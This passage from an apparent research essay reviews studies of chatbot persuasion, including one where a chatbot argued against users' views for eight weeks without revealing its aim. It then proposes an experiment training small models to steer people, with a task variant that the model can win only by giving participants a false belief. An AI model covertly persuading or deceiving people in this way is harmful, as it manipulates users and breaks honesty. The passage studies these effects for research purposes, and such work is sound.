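When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on this group had dropped from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

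Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that hidden persuasion has a much smaller effect than open persuasion, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One version argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The hidden version argued only when users raised the subject, so part of the difference may come from how seldom they did.

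Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of such powerful persuasion outside studies.

These experiments show roughly how large the effects are, but they cannot separate tacit skill from stated psychology. The models had been trained on text about persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues also stated in the prompt which strategy to use. For the donations, for example, they told the models to give concrete facts about what a gift would achieve, a strategy that earlier research had found effective.

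### An experiment that would isolate the tacit part

To find out how much tacit knowledge contributes, researchers could train four small language models that differ only in what they learn about people:

| | No text about people | Text about psychology and persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Real records of choices | Model A | Model B |
| Records with the responses shuffled | Model C | Model D |

The records would come from the two-square task, with payouts assigned at random. Shuffling the responses keeps the format but removes any connection between payouts and choices. Each model would then practise on simulated people fitted to its own records, and try to steer new participants under the rule of 25 payouts per square.

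The text for models A and C would be difficult to prepare. Removing psychology books would not be enough, because novels and ordinary conversations also describe how people influence one another. The researchers might have to use text about subjects such as chemistry and machinery, plus enough vocabulary to ask about squares, payouts and choices.

Before the test, researchers would question model A in several formats and check whether a few examples taught it to answer, because it might have learned to describe people's habits from the choices alone, as the large Qwen3 model did with its own preferences. They would use the controls proposed for the till model. If model A steered people much better than model C but could not state any rule that explained its success, its influence would have to come from tacit knowledge.

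The experiment would be affordable. Scores in Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' experiment varied by about 17 percentage points from person to person. With that much variation, about 180 participants per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two models.

The researchers should then change the task, because tacit skill is most likely to fail in new situations. They could add a third square, or use a game the model can succeed at only by giving the participant a false belief. If model A did as well as model B on the original task but worse on the new ones, the text about psychology would have helped model B to generalise.

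Even then, model B might be using tacit skill it had learned from the text, rather than psychology it could state. The researchers could test this by running model B with and without written reasoning. If it influenced people equally well without written reasoning, it would not need to put its psychology into words to use it.
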